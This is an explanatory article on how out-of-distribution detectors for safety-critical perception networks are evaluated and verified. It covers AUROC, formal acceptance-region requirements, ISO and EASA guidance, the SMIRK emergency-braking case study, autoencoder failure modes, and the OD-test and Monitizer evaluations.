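# Testing and verifying out-of-distribution detectors as safety components

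## What an out-of-distribution detector is and what must be shown about it

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks each input to a trained machine-learning model and raises an alarm when the input is unlike the model's training data. Models need this check because a neural network normally returns an answer to any input. *Trust Your Generator* (2024), a paper proposing one such detector, gives the example of a network trained on images of handwritten digits that outputs one of the ten digits when given a picture of a person. The network's own confidence does not reliably indicate that an input is unlike its training data. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, list over-confidence among the reasons cars and drones that rely on neural networks need a separate safety monitor, since a network can be highly confident when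 it is wrong.

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. This definition is hard to apply because nobody can write down the distribution of street scenes or runway approaches. In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) object that the usual description of OOD data, as data that "differ significantly from the training data", is too loose to settle even which evaluation metric to use.

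### From a score to a decision

A detector computes an outlier score s(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold κ that its designers fixed beforehand. If s(x) is above κ, the detector rejects the input and the system switches to a fallback, such as a backup sensor or a controlled stop. Otherwise, the detector accepts the input and the system uses the model's output.

Methods differ mainly in how they compute the score. Softmax confidence uses the classifier's last layer, which turns raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one; the outlier score is high when the largest of these numbers is low. Distance in feature space measures how far the network's internal representation of an input is from those of the training data. For reconstruction error, a second network rebuilds the input from a compressed version, and the score is high when the copy is poor. Neuron-range methods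 record the range of values each neuron in a hidden layer produces on the training data and flag an input if any neuron's value falls outside its range, so their score may be just a yes or no.

In an invented example, a car's camera feeds a network trained on dry streets in daylight, and engineers grade the detector on a test set of ten frames. Four of the frames are outliers, the usual word for OOD inputs used to tune or test a detector.

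| Frame | Kind | Score | Decision at κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty street | ID | 0.05 | accept |
| Pedestrian on a crossing | ID | 0.10 | accept |
| Parked cars | ID | 0.20 | accept |
| Light fog | outlier | 0.25 | accept (miss) |
| Cyclist | ID | 0.30 | accept |
| Low sun in the lens | ID | 0.45 | accept |
| Snowfall | outlier | 0.55 | reject |
| Street-market crowd | ID | 0.60 | reject (false alarm) |
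| Loose horse on the road | outlier | 0.80 | reject |
| Image from a failed sensor | outlier | 0.90 | reject |

A false alarm occurs when the detector rejects an ID input, and a miss occurs when it accepts an OOD input. Here the detector rejects one of six ID frames, a false-alarm rate of 17%, and accepts one of four outliers, a miss rate of 25%. Moving the threshold κ trades one error for the other. At κ = 0.22, the detector catches every outlier but rejects three of the six ID frames. At κ = 0.7, it raises no false alarms but misses both the fog and the snow.

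To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Four outliers and six ID frames make 24 pairs. The horse and the failed sensor each score higher than all six ID frames, the snow scores higher than five, and the fog scores higher than three. The outlier therefore has the higher score in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

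The AUROC does not depend on the threshold κ, although the detector in the car has to run at one particular κ. It also ignores how rare outliers are, and *Trust Your Generator* repeats an older warning that the measure may mislead when one class is much more common than the other. For example, a detector that raises false alarms on 1% of normal frames and misses 10% of outliers would look respectable in a results table. If it monitors a camera at ten frames a second and one frame in 10,000 is an outlier, an hour of driving produces about 360 false alarms and three true ones. If a driver or a braking controller reacted to every alarm, more than 99% of those reactions would be to false alarms.

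### The operating domain and the safety case

Inputs can depart from the training data in two ways. In a covariate shift, the appearance of the inputs changes but the right answers stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines this formally as a change in the input density p(x) but not in the label distribution p(y|x). Its examples include a vision model trained by day and deployed at night, heavier rain or fog than the designers expected, a camera that has begun to blur, and a software module that uses Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. The fog, the snow and the failed sensor in the table are also covariate shifts.

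A semantic shift brings new content, like the horse. Ferreira and colleagues cite a network trained on a dataset of street scenes that has no class for dogs; when a dog crosses the road, no answer available to the network is correct. (They call this case "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for familiar objects in unfamiliar guise, such as an overturned truck. The broader sense covers both.)

Engineers promise safety only inside an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which a system is meant to operate. The ODD differs from the training distribution, as Hodge and colleagues illustrate with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for the European market. A rare European sign is inside the ODD but may appear in only a handful of training images. The model may also fail to learn a sign that has adequate training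 images, because of the settings the developers chose for training. A detector that only recognised foreign signs would miss the other two problems.

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the process Hodge and colleagues describe, engineers start from safety requirements for the whole vehicle, work out how each machine-learning component could contribute to a hazard, and set requirements for that component. Someone must approve the safety case before deployment and maintain it for as long as the system runs.

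In this argument, the detector is what safety engineers call a checker. One component, the doer, performs the function, and a second component, the checker, monitors it and can overrule it. The network sometimes errs, so the argument depends on the detector catching inputs on which errors are likely. If the detector misses one, the car drives on as it would have without a detector, but someone will have approved the car on the assumption that the detector worked.

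Engineers could trust traditional checkers because they were simple. Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that must not hit people. Its monitor compares the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle, and an engineer can review that comparison in minutes. No such rule exists for "this image is unlike the training images", and Cheng and colleagues observe that many of the best detectors are themselves machine-learned components. Several families of scores are also computed from the internal values of the network they are meant to check. If that network maps a foggy street to nearly the same internal values as a clear one, a distance computed from those values will be small. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the checker needs even more engineering rigour than usual, and they list the requirements it would have to meet.

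### What the accepted region must satisfy

Write A for the set of all inputs that the detector accepts at its threshold, so A = {x : s(x) ≤ κ}. Write D for the operating domain as people have specified it, and C for the set of inputs on which the network is certain of its prediction. Cheng and colleagues require that

- A ⊆ D: every accepted input lies inside the operating domain;
- A ⊆ C: every accepted input lies where the network is certain.

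The domain inclusion requires, for example, that the detector reject every image of snow if the developer has excluded snow from the operating domain.

To reach the certainty inclusion, Cheng and colleagues start from the aim of keeping the whole system's error rate below some ε within the operating domain. They split this into two cases. When the network reports that it is uncertain, they count its output as correct, because the system can act on the report. When the network is certain, its error rate must be below ε. Together these cases achieve the aim, but neither constrains the detector, since the network can be uncertain about an input that the detector accepts. They therefore add the requirement that the detector reject every input on which the network is uncertain, which is equivalent to A ⊆ C.

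Cheng and colleagues suggest testing whether the network is "certain" at x by checking whether its prediction there is correct, then perturbing x slightly at random many times and looking at the predictions for these neighbours as well. C is then a region in which the network is reliable, whatever confidence it reports. High reported confidence is not enough to count as "certain", for the reason Ferreira and colleagues give.

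The two inclusions do not specify how D and C relate to each other, so a developer can gather evidence for each separately. They also do not require the detector to produce well-calibrated probabilities; evidence that the network's error rate stays below ε inside A may be enough. Cheng and colleagues criticize the expected calibration error, a common metric for the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, because a good value supports no direct safety claim and optimizing for it encourages over-engineering.

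A detector that rejects everything satisfies both inclusions, because A is then empty. The inclusions restrict only missed detections. A usable system also needs a limit on false alarms, which Cheng and colleagues do not include in their list of requirements. This limit matters for safety as well as convenience, because an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway is also a hazard.

The domain inclusion also depends on how people define the domain. Cheng and colleagues note that if the domain is "Munich", a standard detector is unlikely to tell a Munich street from one in another German city. Satellite positioning can easily enforce that limit where an image score cannot. They advise describing the domain by attributes visible in the data, such as weather or the features of pedestrians.

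Benchmark scores are limited evidence for these inclusions, because an inclusion is a claim about every accepted input and a single counterexample refutes it. The fog frame in the table refutes A ⊆ D, and would still do so if the test set held a thousand easier outliers and the AUROC were 0.99. Even for the weaker claim that accepted inputs *rarely* fall outside D, the strength of the evidence depends on where the benchmark's outliers came from. The experiments in *Trust Your Generator* are typical of the field. The networks learned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and many of the test outliers were handwritten digits, house numbers, clothing and textures, alongside blurred, rotated or deliberately attacked versions of the original photographs. Separating a photograph of a lorry from a handwritten 7 is evidence that A excludes handwriting, but it is little evidence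 of how the detector performs at the boundary of a car's operating domain, where fog thickens and light fails.

Benchmark labels are the problem for the certainty inclusion. A benchmark marks each input as ID or OOD and counts every accepted ID input as a success. Suppose the network fails to detect a pedestrian in the low-sun frame. The frame is ID and the detector accepts it, so the network's error does not change the false-alarm rate or the AUROC, and nothing flags the wrong prediction to the car. Ferreira and colleagues argue more generally that some OOD data are harmless and some ID data are dangerous, and they would judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions. *Trust Your Generator* takes the same approach with its "model scope", the set of inputs for which the model's output matches the true answer.

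Grading a detector by the network's errors is a better way to test A ⊆ C, but it does not test A ⊆ D. The network may well identify every car in the snowfall frame, and an error-based test would then count the rejection of that frame as a false alarm. A developer who has excluded snow needs that rejection, because nobody has shown that the network will do as well on the next snowy frame. The same frame can therefore have opposite labels under the two inclusions, so a single score that mixes them is not evidence for either.

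### What the standards bodies ask

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard on hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because the specification was inadequate or a component performed less well than its task demands. An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults. A detector that runs exactly as built and still accepts the fog frame is a natural example of such a performance insufficiency, and *Trust Your Generator* places this kind of detection within the scope of ISO 21448. The standard gives guidance on design, verification, validation and activities after release.

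ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the companion to ISO 21448 for machine learning. It addresses risk from "output insufficiencies" of AI elements in the vehicle, and from systematic errors and random hardware errors. It also describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to build a "convincing safety assurance claim". ISO has marked both documents for revision. ISO's summaries of the two documents do not mention OOD detectors. In August 2024, some months before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, *Trust Your Generator* reported that no norm was known to prescribe a particular detection method.

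Aviation guidance is more direct. Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the ODD of its machine-learning part, which states the same conditions in finer detail. Under one objective, the applicant should design the system to be able to monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD boundaries where performance is guaranteed, in both parameter range and distribution. Distribution matters because airspeed, altitude and visibility can each be within range even if their combination never occurred in the training data. Another objective calls for monitoring the system's confidence in its outputs. These objectives come close to the domain and certainty inclusions respectively, but EASA describes abilities the system should have and sets no permitted miss rate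 for them.

According to EASA, checking the limits of the domain can be relatively simple when a sensor delivers a few numbers, but it is much harder for images. The concept paper suggests that an OOD discriminator "could be envisaged" for images. Besides detection, EASA expects the system to have functions that keep operation safe once an input has fallen outside the domain. The agency wrote that it would at first accept no machine-learning components at the two most demanding assurance levels for airborne equipment, in part because means of compliance for the harder objectives did not exist yet.

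Issue 02 describes itself as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA (2026) lists two later steps: a proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (10 November 2025) and a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper (3 June 2026). EASA took comments on the proposed Issue 03 until 12 August 2026.

### Why misses are harder to measure than false alarms

The first of the two error rates a developer must measure is the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that s(x) > κ when x comes from P, the distribution of ID inputs. P is the only distribution from which the developer already has data. If the detector rejects 100 of 10,000 fresh ID frames, the estimated rate is 1%, with a standard 95% interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%. The frames have to be independent, so they should come from many separate drives, and they have to reflect the conditions in which the car will operate.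 These are ordinary requirements for a data-collection team, and more driving narrows the interval.

The miss rate is the probability that s(x) ≤ κ when x comes from some other distribution, Q, which covers everything else the camera will capture. *Trust Your Generator* describes detection as distinguishing one particular distribution from infinitely many others. A developer who fills a test set with outliers is choosing a Q, and results on outliers that people have already thought of may be a poor guide to results on the rest. Cheng and colleagues propose sampling from a fleet's ordinary driving instead, so that unusual inputs appear at their natural rate.

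In the ten-frame example, the AUROC and miss rate depend heavily on which outliers are chosen. With the same detector, threshold and six ID frames, replacing the four outliers with four frames of light fog, each scoring 0.25, lowers the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.5 and raises the miss rate to 100%. If the replacements are instead four images from failed sensors, each scoring 0.90, the AUROC is 1 and there are no misses. The false-alarm rate is one in six in all three cases.

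## An emergency-braking demonstrator whose detector was tested on five shapes

SMIRK is a demonstration system that brakes a simulated car when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its complete safety case, source code and images, so a reader can trace the evidence for its out-of-distribution detector back to individual test objects. They followed AMLAS, a University of York procedure that calls for 34 pieces of documentation and evidence about a machine-learning component, from safety requirements to integration tests. SMIRK runs in ESI Pro-SiVIC, an industry-grade driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

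### From the radar to the brake

Several components have to agree before SMIRK brakes:

1. The radar detects an object, and software calculates the time to collision on the assumption that car and object keep moving as they are. If it is under four seconds, the next step begins.
2. YOLOv5, an off-the-shelf object-detection network that the developers trained to recognise pedestrians, processes the latest camera image and outputs a box around any pedestrian it finds.
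3. If there is a box, an autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training data. This is the OOD detector.
4. A rule engine applies sanity checks, for example that pedestrians do not fly.
5. The brake manager applies full braking.

The autoencoder therefore receives only images in which YOLOv5 has detected a pedestrian, correctly or not. If it rejects the image, SMIRK does not brake and the human driver stays in control. The autoencoder is meant to prevent "ghost braking", an emergency stop for something that is not a pedestrian.

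Rejection is therefore less obviously safe than in a car with a backup sensor. The car may brake hard for no reason if the autoencoder misses an outlier, and it does not brake for a real person if the autoencoder raises a false alarm. The hazard analysis rated both outcomes as potentially fatal. According to the analysis, however, a driver can still brake for a pedestrian when SMIRK does not, but has no chance to counteract a sudden full stop. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single false alarm switches off automatic braking for that pedestrian for the rest of the encounter.

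The developers call this arrangement of checks a safety cage. It grew out of SMILE, a series of Swedish research projects. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) traces the work from interviews in 2018 about car-safety standards, through an autoencoder that separated foggy from clear motorway scenes, to SMIRK. Earlier work in the projects had shown how much a result can depend on the choice of outliers. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues ran three detectors on the VGG16 image classifier. The AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89 when the outliers were photographs of house numbers, but between 0.06 and 0.33, far worse than chance, when they were random noise.

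### One pedestrian on an empty road

SMIRK's operational design domain is a single-lane rural road with clear markings and open green fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. The car travels at no more than 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and no object except at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions because they wanted to finish a complete safety case, and they report that even this one became large.

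A small domain makes in-distribution inputs easy to cover. The simulator's catalogue had eight suitable people, and the developers scripted 616 scenarios for each, varying walking speed, direction and distance, 4,928 in total. But a small domain also makes many ordinary sights OOD. A second pedestrian, a parked car, a wet road and dusk are all outside SMIRK's domain. Cheng and colleagues require every accepted input to lie inside the domain, so to meet their requirement the system would have to reject all of these.

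For outliers, the developers used five basic shapes from the same catalogue: a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder. Each shape crossed the road in 20 scenarios, from the left or the right at ten distances between 10 and 100 metres. It moved at right angles to the road at 4 metres per second. There were 100 outlier scenarios in total, about one for every 49 with a pedestrian. The developers then divided the people and shapes among the data sets so that none appeared in more than one.

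| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | cylinder |
| Internal test | woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | sphere, cone |
| Final verification | woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | cube, pyramid |

The verification images were not used in development, and the final tests were led by engineers from a company that had not worked on the machine-learning model.

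### How the developers set the threshold

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder g compresses an input x into a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder h tries to rebuild the input from that list, giving x̂ = h(g(x)). The outlier score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the n values of the input and those of the copy:

s(x) = (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

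Training makes this error small on the training data. Ideally, the compressed list has room only for what the training images have in common, so the copy of anything else is poor. SMIRK's encoder reduces its input by 96.66%, to 1,024 numbers.

Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting major changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but the background dominated the reconstruction error, so a shape on the road changed it too little. They then switched to the contents of the YOLOv5 bounding box, stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian. The final detector therefore examines the object and very little of the scene around it. The reported outlier tests used only shapes, so they provide no evidence that SMIRK would notice fog or darkness.

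The developers set the threshold κ to 0.004 so that the number of images rejected in their validation data, which was part of the development set, roughly equalled the number of outliers there. The only outliers in that data were cylinders, which made up 0.23% of the development images. If the 27,843 validation images had the same share, the threshold was based on about 64 images of one shape.

Even for the cylinder, the method worked only at a distance, because at close range the cylinder's reconstruction errors overlapped with those of pedestrians in the validation images. The separation improved as the developers excluded objects nearer than 10, 20 or 30 metres. They chose 10 metres as a compromise between accuracy and availability, and switched the detector off for anything closer. They attribute the overlap to a shortage of close-up training images. At 70 km/h, a car is 78 metres from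 an object when the time to collision falls to four seconds, so the 10-metre cutoff matters mostly for objects that appear late.

### Test results

The developers set limits on false detections and undetected pedestrians for the pedestrian-recognition component as a whole. A false detection is a box that contains no pedestrian or fits one badly, meaning that it and the correct box share less than half of the area they cover together. An undetected pedestrian is one for whom the component reports no box.

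| Error | Limit | Internal test, YOLOv5 alone | Internal test, with autoencoder | Verification, YOLOv5 alone | Verification, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Undetected pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

Without the autoencoder, SMIRK would have exceeded its limit on false detections in both tests. The developers had set YOLOv5's confidence threshold to meet that limit with a margin on the development data, where the only outlier shape was the cylinder. On spheres and cones, which came from the same catalogue as the cylinder, the false-detection rate was four times the limit.

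In both the internal test and verification, the autoencoder rejected every shape that YOLOv5 had mistaken for a pedestrian. The remaining false detections, 13 in the internal test and 23 in verification, were badly fitting boxes around real pedestrians, so braking would have been correct.

The autoencoder also increased the number of images with undetected pedestrians within 50 metres in the verification data, from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional images, 2,546 showed the construction worker, 203 the child and 13 the woman. The three people in the development data wore casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder probably responded to an unfamiliar appearance, as it should. But SMIRK's stated domain includes construction workers, so flagging them was a false alarm.

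Borg and colleagues apply the 7% limit to all three people together, and the combined rate of 3.2% passes. Children, whom they single out as the most troublesome group, also pass, at 0.81%. Their figures allow an estimate of about 8% for the construction worker, which is above the limit. Each person went through the same scripted scenarios, so each accounts for about a third of the 92,000 images within 50 metres, where all the additional failures occurred. Another requirement is that pedestrians be identified regardless of their appearance, but it sets no numerical limit.

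The result for a requirement on image sequences is also less clear than the published verdict suggests. The requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, no pedestrian within 80 metres is missed in more than one image. The autoencoder raised the share of failing sequences in the verification data from 0.13% to 2.3%. The developers recorded a pass because they compared this figure with a limit of 3%, but the written requirement allows only 1%.

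Tests of the complete system went better. The developers ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, then repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for a shape. It started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios, including four with the construction worker. It still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25, where the person started only 15 or 20 metres from the car.

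### How much the held-out shapes add

The developers did not use the cube or the pyramid during development, so tuning the detector to the test objects cannot explain the good result. The test objects are still similar to the development object, though. All five are plain geometric solids from one catalogue, drawn by the same software against the same fields, and in the image data they move along the same paths at the same speed. Independent engineers ran the final tests, but the people who built the system had selected all five shapes.

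The verification evidence is also narrow, because only two shapes were new and one of them, the cube, apparently tested the autoencoder little or not at all. An outlier tests the autoencoder only if YOLOv5 first detects it as a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues name pyramids and children as the sources of false detections in the verification data and do not mention cubes. The autoencoder removed 307 false detections within 80 metres, nearly all of them shapes. If these shapes were pyramids, they came from at most 16 scenarios, since the pyramid crossed from two sides at eight distances in that range. Successive images of a pyramid crossing an empty road are nearly identical, so the 307 rejections amount to far fewer than 307 independent tests.

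The developers acknowledge much of this. They write that the diversity of their negative examples is "very limited", because only scripted objects appear in the simulator and little else varies apart from the clouds. They consider it an open question how to specify requirements for such examples in simulated data. They also gave every shape the same simplified radar signature, and accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results. They use an animal and a traffic cone as examples when explaining ghost braking. The cone in the catalogue may count as a traffic cone, but no test included an animal.

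### When an autoencoder copies an outlier well

The detector may also be unreliable because it uses an autoencoder. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct an input almost perfectly even when that input is far from all the training data. The detector then accepts the input.

An example with two numbers per input shows why. Suppose all the training points lie on a diagonal line between (1, 1) and (3, 3). An autoencoder that can store only one number can store the average of the two and output it twice. It copies (2, 2) exactly. It turns (1, 3) into (2, 2), an error of 1, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 rejects that point. But the autoencoder has learned only the line, not where the training data stop on it. It therefore also copies (1000, 1000) exactly, and the detector accepts a point hundreds of times further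 out than any in training.

Bouman and Heskes prove the general version for linear autoencoders, whose encoder and decoder only multiply and add. A linear autoencoder that compresses each input to d numbers reproduces every point on a d-dimensional flat surface fitted to the data. This surface extends without limit, so it contains points arbitrarily far from all the training data that still have zero error.

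Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, but many behave almost linearly away from their training data. Many are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Far enough from the training data, moving the input further out no longer changes which units are active, so the network acts as a linear one. In experiments on two-dimensional data, small ReLU networks reconstructed inputs almost perfectly in some regions well outside the data. Networks built from sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, did better, but one trained on two separate clusters had a band of low reconstruction error between them.

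Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training images in the way that (1000, 1000) is far from (3, 3). Bouman and Heskes therefore also trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. It compressed each image to two numbers, so they could scan the possible pairs, decode each pair into an image and measure how well the autoencoder copied that image. One decoded image looked like none of the three digits. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error of any training image was 8.47, so the detector would have rated it as more normal than every training image.

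The failure appeared in only some networks, depending on which digits served as normal data and on the random numbers used to start training. In some cases, a region of low error vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Bouman and Heskes conclude that autoencoders often appear to work well, but that nobody can accurately judge whether a given autoencoder will fail without examples of the anomalies it will face.

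SMIRK's tests were not suited to finding this problem. The developers fixed the shapes in advance and measured the error on each, while Bouman and Heskes started from the trained autoencoder and looked for images that it copies well. A perfect score on a handful of shapes does not show that an autoencoder is reliable, because it may still copy other unfamiliar images with low error. During development, SMIRK's developers did find an overlap at close range between the cylinder and pedestrians, of whom the network had seen few close-up images. They responded with a distance limit but did not look for other images with low error.

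Bouman and Heskes recommend such a search as a minimum check. Nobody can scan every combination of 1,024 compressed numbers, as one can with two, so for larger networks they suggest an optimisation procedure that adjusts the numbers step by step. For SMIRK, the search would also need to check that YOLOv5 finds a pedestrian in the image, because otherwise an odd image that the autoencoder copies well does no harm.

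The two networks may well fail on the same objects. Both learned from images of the same three people, and YOLOv5 is most likely to misclassify objects that closely resemble a person, such as a mannequin or a life-size photograph on an advertising board. An autoencoder trained mainly on people would probably reproduce these well and so fail to flag them. A pyramid is easier to flag, even when YOLOv5 classifies it as a pedestrian, because it lacks the head, limbs and clothes that the autoencoder learned to reproduce.

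## Why known outliers say little about unknown ones

SMIRK's developers tested its detector on shapes they had picked themselves. No test team can choose examples of inputs that nobody foresaw, because choosing an example means foreseeing it. A team can add horses, mattresses and overturned lorries to its test set, but the results still cover only the kinds of input it thought of.

The team can partly address this problem by tuning the detector on some kinds of known outlier and testing it on others. If it catches a kind very different from those it was tuned on, that is some evidence that it will catch unknown kinds too. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the outliers on the road differ from the known ones in the way that the known ones differ from each other.

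### Tuning on one outlier set and testing on another

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, turned this idea into a procedure called OD-test. The usual evaluation at the time used two datasets, one of normal images and one of outliers, so researchers tuned and graded a detector on the same kind of outlier. OD-test uses three datasets:

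1. The tester picks a source dataset, which defines what is in-distribution, and trains whatever the method needs on it. For softmax confidence, this is an ordinary image classifier.
2. The tester picks a second dataset as the known outliers and uses it, together with source images kept back from training, to set the method's remaining parameters. Softmax confidence has only one, the threshold κ.
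3. The tester picks a third dataset that the detector has never met, gives its images the same weight as fresh source images, and records the share of correct decisions. Guessing would score 50%.
4. The tester repeats this for every compatible combination of datasets and averages the results.

Shafaei and colleagues used each of six datasets in turn as the source. The datasets ranged from small grey images of handwritten digits, with 784 numbers per image, to colour photographs with 27,648. Each source had seven or eight compatible outlier sets, including two kinds of random noise, which made 46 pairs. Combining each source with one outlier set for tuning and a different one for testing gave 308 triplets. They tested 34 versions of the detection methods on all 308, for a total of more than 10,000 experiments.

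The clearest result came from a neural network trained directly to separate the source images from the known outliers. It was almost perfect on the two datasets it had learned from, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third. If it still recognised nearly all the source images, it must have missed almost two thirds of the new outliers.

Other methods also looked better with two datasets than with three. In general, the two-dataset evaluation overstated accuracy more for methods that had more freedom to fit the known outliers.

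| Method | What the tester fits to the known outliers | Result on unseen outlier sets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct classifier, source against outliers | the whole network | fell from near-perfect to 68% |
| ODIN, softmax confidence after a slight change to the input | threshold, size of the change, scaling of the outputs | best on high-dimensional images, but below 80% |
| Softmax confidence | threshold | worse on average than the distance to the single nearest training image |
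| Distance to the nearest training images | weights on the distances | as good as any method on small images, close to guessing on large ones |
| Autoencoder error | threshold and a central value | nearly perfect on digits, but much worse on complex images |
| PixelCNN++, a model that estimates how probable an image is | threshold | worse than the autoencoder on every source, and sometimes worse than guessing |
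| Disagreement among five networks, or among repeated runs of one | threshold | worse than a simple classifier fitted to one network's raw outputs |

On realistic, high-dimensional images, all the methods averaged between 60% and 78%, and Shafaei and colleagues concluded that none was suitable for such images without further work. Most methods also did much worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten. Both datasets contain the same number of images of the same size, so image size was not the only cause. Several methods detected outliers better with the older of two network designs, although the newer one classified images more accurately.

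Unlike SMIRK's autoencoder, the one in these experiments rejected images with unusually low reconstruction error as well as those with unusually high error, because outliers turned out to include both. A rule like this would have rejected the odd image that Bouman and Heskes found, which their autoencoder reconstructed far better than any training image.

The percentages matter less than the procedure because the evaluation dates from 2019, the detectors are older, and the networks were small by later standards. The third dataset was new to the detector, but the researchers took it from the standard collections of their field, so the average only estimates how a detector would do on another dataset of that sort. The 308 triplets also provide less evidence than their number suggests, since they all reuse the same six sources and nine outlier sets.

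Later benchmarks also separate the outliers used for tuning from those used for testing. In *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021), the network learns 40 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. The other 60 classes serve as "near" outliers, and house numbers, textures, indoor and outdoor scenes and noise serve as "far" ones. A separate "external" dataset is available for tuning. Some earlier researchers had tuned their methods on samples of the same outliers they tested on. Kim and colleagues call this practically infeasible, since a developer has no such samples before deployment. They also removed external and far classes that were too close in meaning to the ones the network had learned.

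Kim and colleagues tested whether a method's confidence separates correct predictions from everything else, including the network's mistakes on normal images. Averaging several networks' predictions did best on this broader test, although the same idea had done poorly in OD-test. Methods that were good at finding the network's mistakes were often poor at finding outliers, and some popular outlier detectors made the mistakes harder to find. Each method worked only on particular kinds of unknown input.

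### Tuning a monitor for one kind of shift

A developer with a particular hazard in mind may want to tune a detector for it. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) describes a software tool that does this for 19 published detectors, which the paper calls monitors. The user names a kind of outlier to catch and a minimum share of normal images to accept. The tool searches for the best settings and reports the result separately for each kind of outlier. Some outliers are normal images distorted by, for instance, blur or noise, and others come from different datasets.

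In one experiment, Azeem and colleagues used a network that classified handwritten digits and tuned each monitor to catch CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of normal digits. The table shows the share of images that two of the monitors rejected. The Gaussian monitor models the usual values of the network's neurons with bell curves, and the energy monitor computes a score from the network's raw outputs.

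| Images | Gaussian monitor | Energy monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal digits (false alarms) | 29% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, the target of the tuning | 99% | 17% |
| Textures | 99% | 23% |
| House numbers | 93% | 38% |
| Japanese characters | 91% | 31% |
| Digits with inverted colours | 100% | 0% |
| Digits with altered contrast | 43% | 2% |
| Digits with Gaussian noise | 29% | 8% |
| Blurred digits | 20% | 6% |

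The Gaussian monitor generalised well from photographs to textures, house numbers and Japanese characters. But it rejected noisy digits no more often than normal ones, and blurred digits less often. On noisy digits, it did no better than a monitor that rejected 29% of all images at random. A developer who saw only the 99% result for photographs would have had no sign of these failures.

When Azeem and colleagues tuned the monitors for Japanese characters instead, the ranking changed. The Gaussian monitor became worse at detecting noise, and the energy monitor overtook it on noisy, blurred and rotated digits. The search method may explain part of this change, because the energy monitor's settings came from a random search in the first experiment and a systematic one in the second.

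Some monitors perform very differently on different outliers even without tuning. GradNorm, for example, had an AUROC of 0.89 on digits with Gaussian noise and 0.84 on Japanese characters, but 0.00 on inverted digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. It rated practically every photograph as more normal than every digit. Reversing its score would fix its results on photographs but ruin them on noise and Japanese characters.

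The hardware also affected the results. Two monitors depend on a covariance matrix, a table of how the network's internal values vary together. Graphics processors and ordinary processors round numbers slightly differently, here by up to about one part in a million, and the standard routine for this matrix sometimes greatly magnified the difference. One monitor's AUROC on inverted digits was 1.00 on a graphics processor and 0.12 on an ordinary one. A safety component's test results from a laboratory machine may therefore not hold on the vehicle's computer.

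### Why every detector has outliers it cannot catch

A better detector would not entirely escape the problem. Let A again be the set of inputs that the detector accepts, so that its miss rate on an outlier distribution Q is Q(A), the probability that Q assigns to A. Unless the detector rejects every input, there is a Q that lies entirely inside A. For that Q, Q(A) = 1, so the detector misses every outlier that Q produces.

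The Q in this argument may be harmless. A camera pointed at one empty street produces a distribution unlike the training distribution P, but every frame is normal and the detector should accept it. The argument matters for safety only if A contains inputs the detector should reject. Catching 10,000 known outliers does not rule out such inputs, because those outliers all lie outside A and provide little evidence about what lies inside it.

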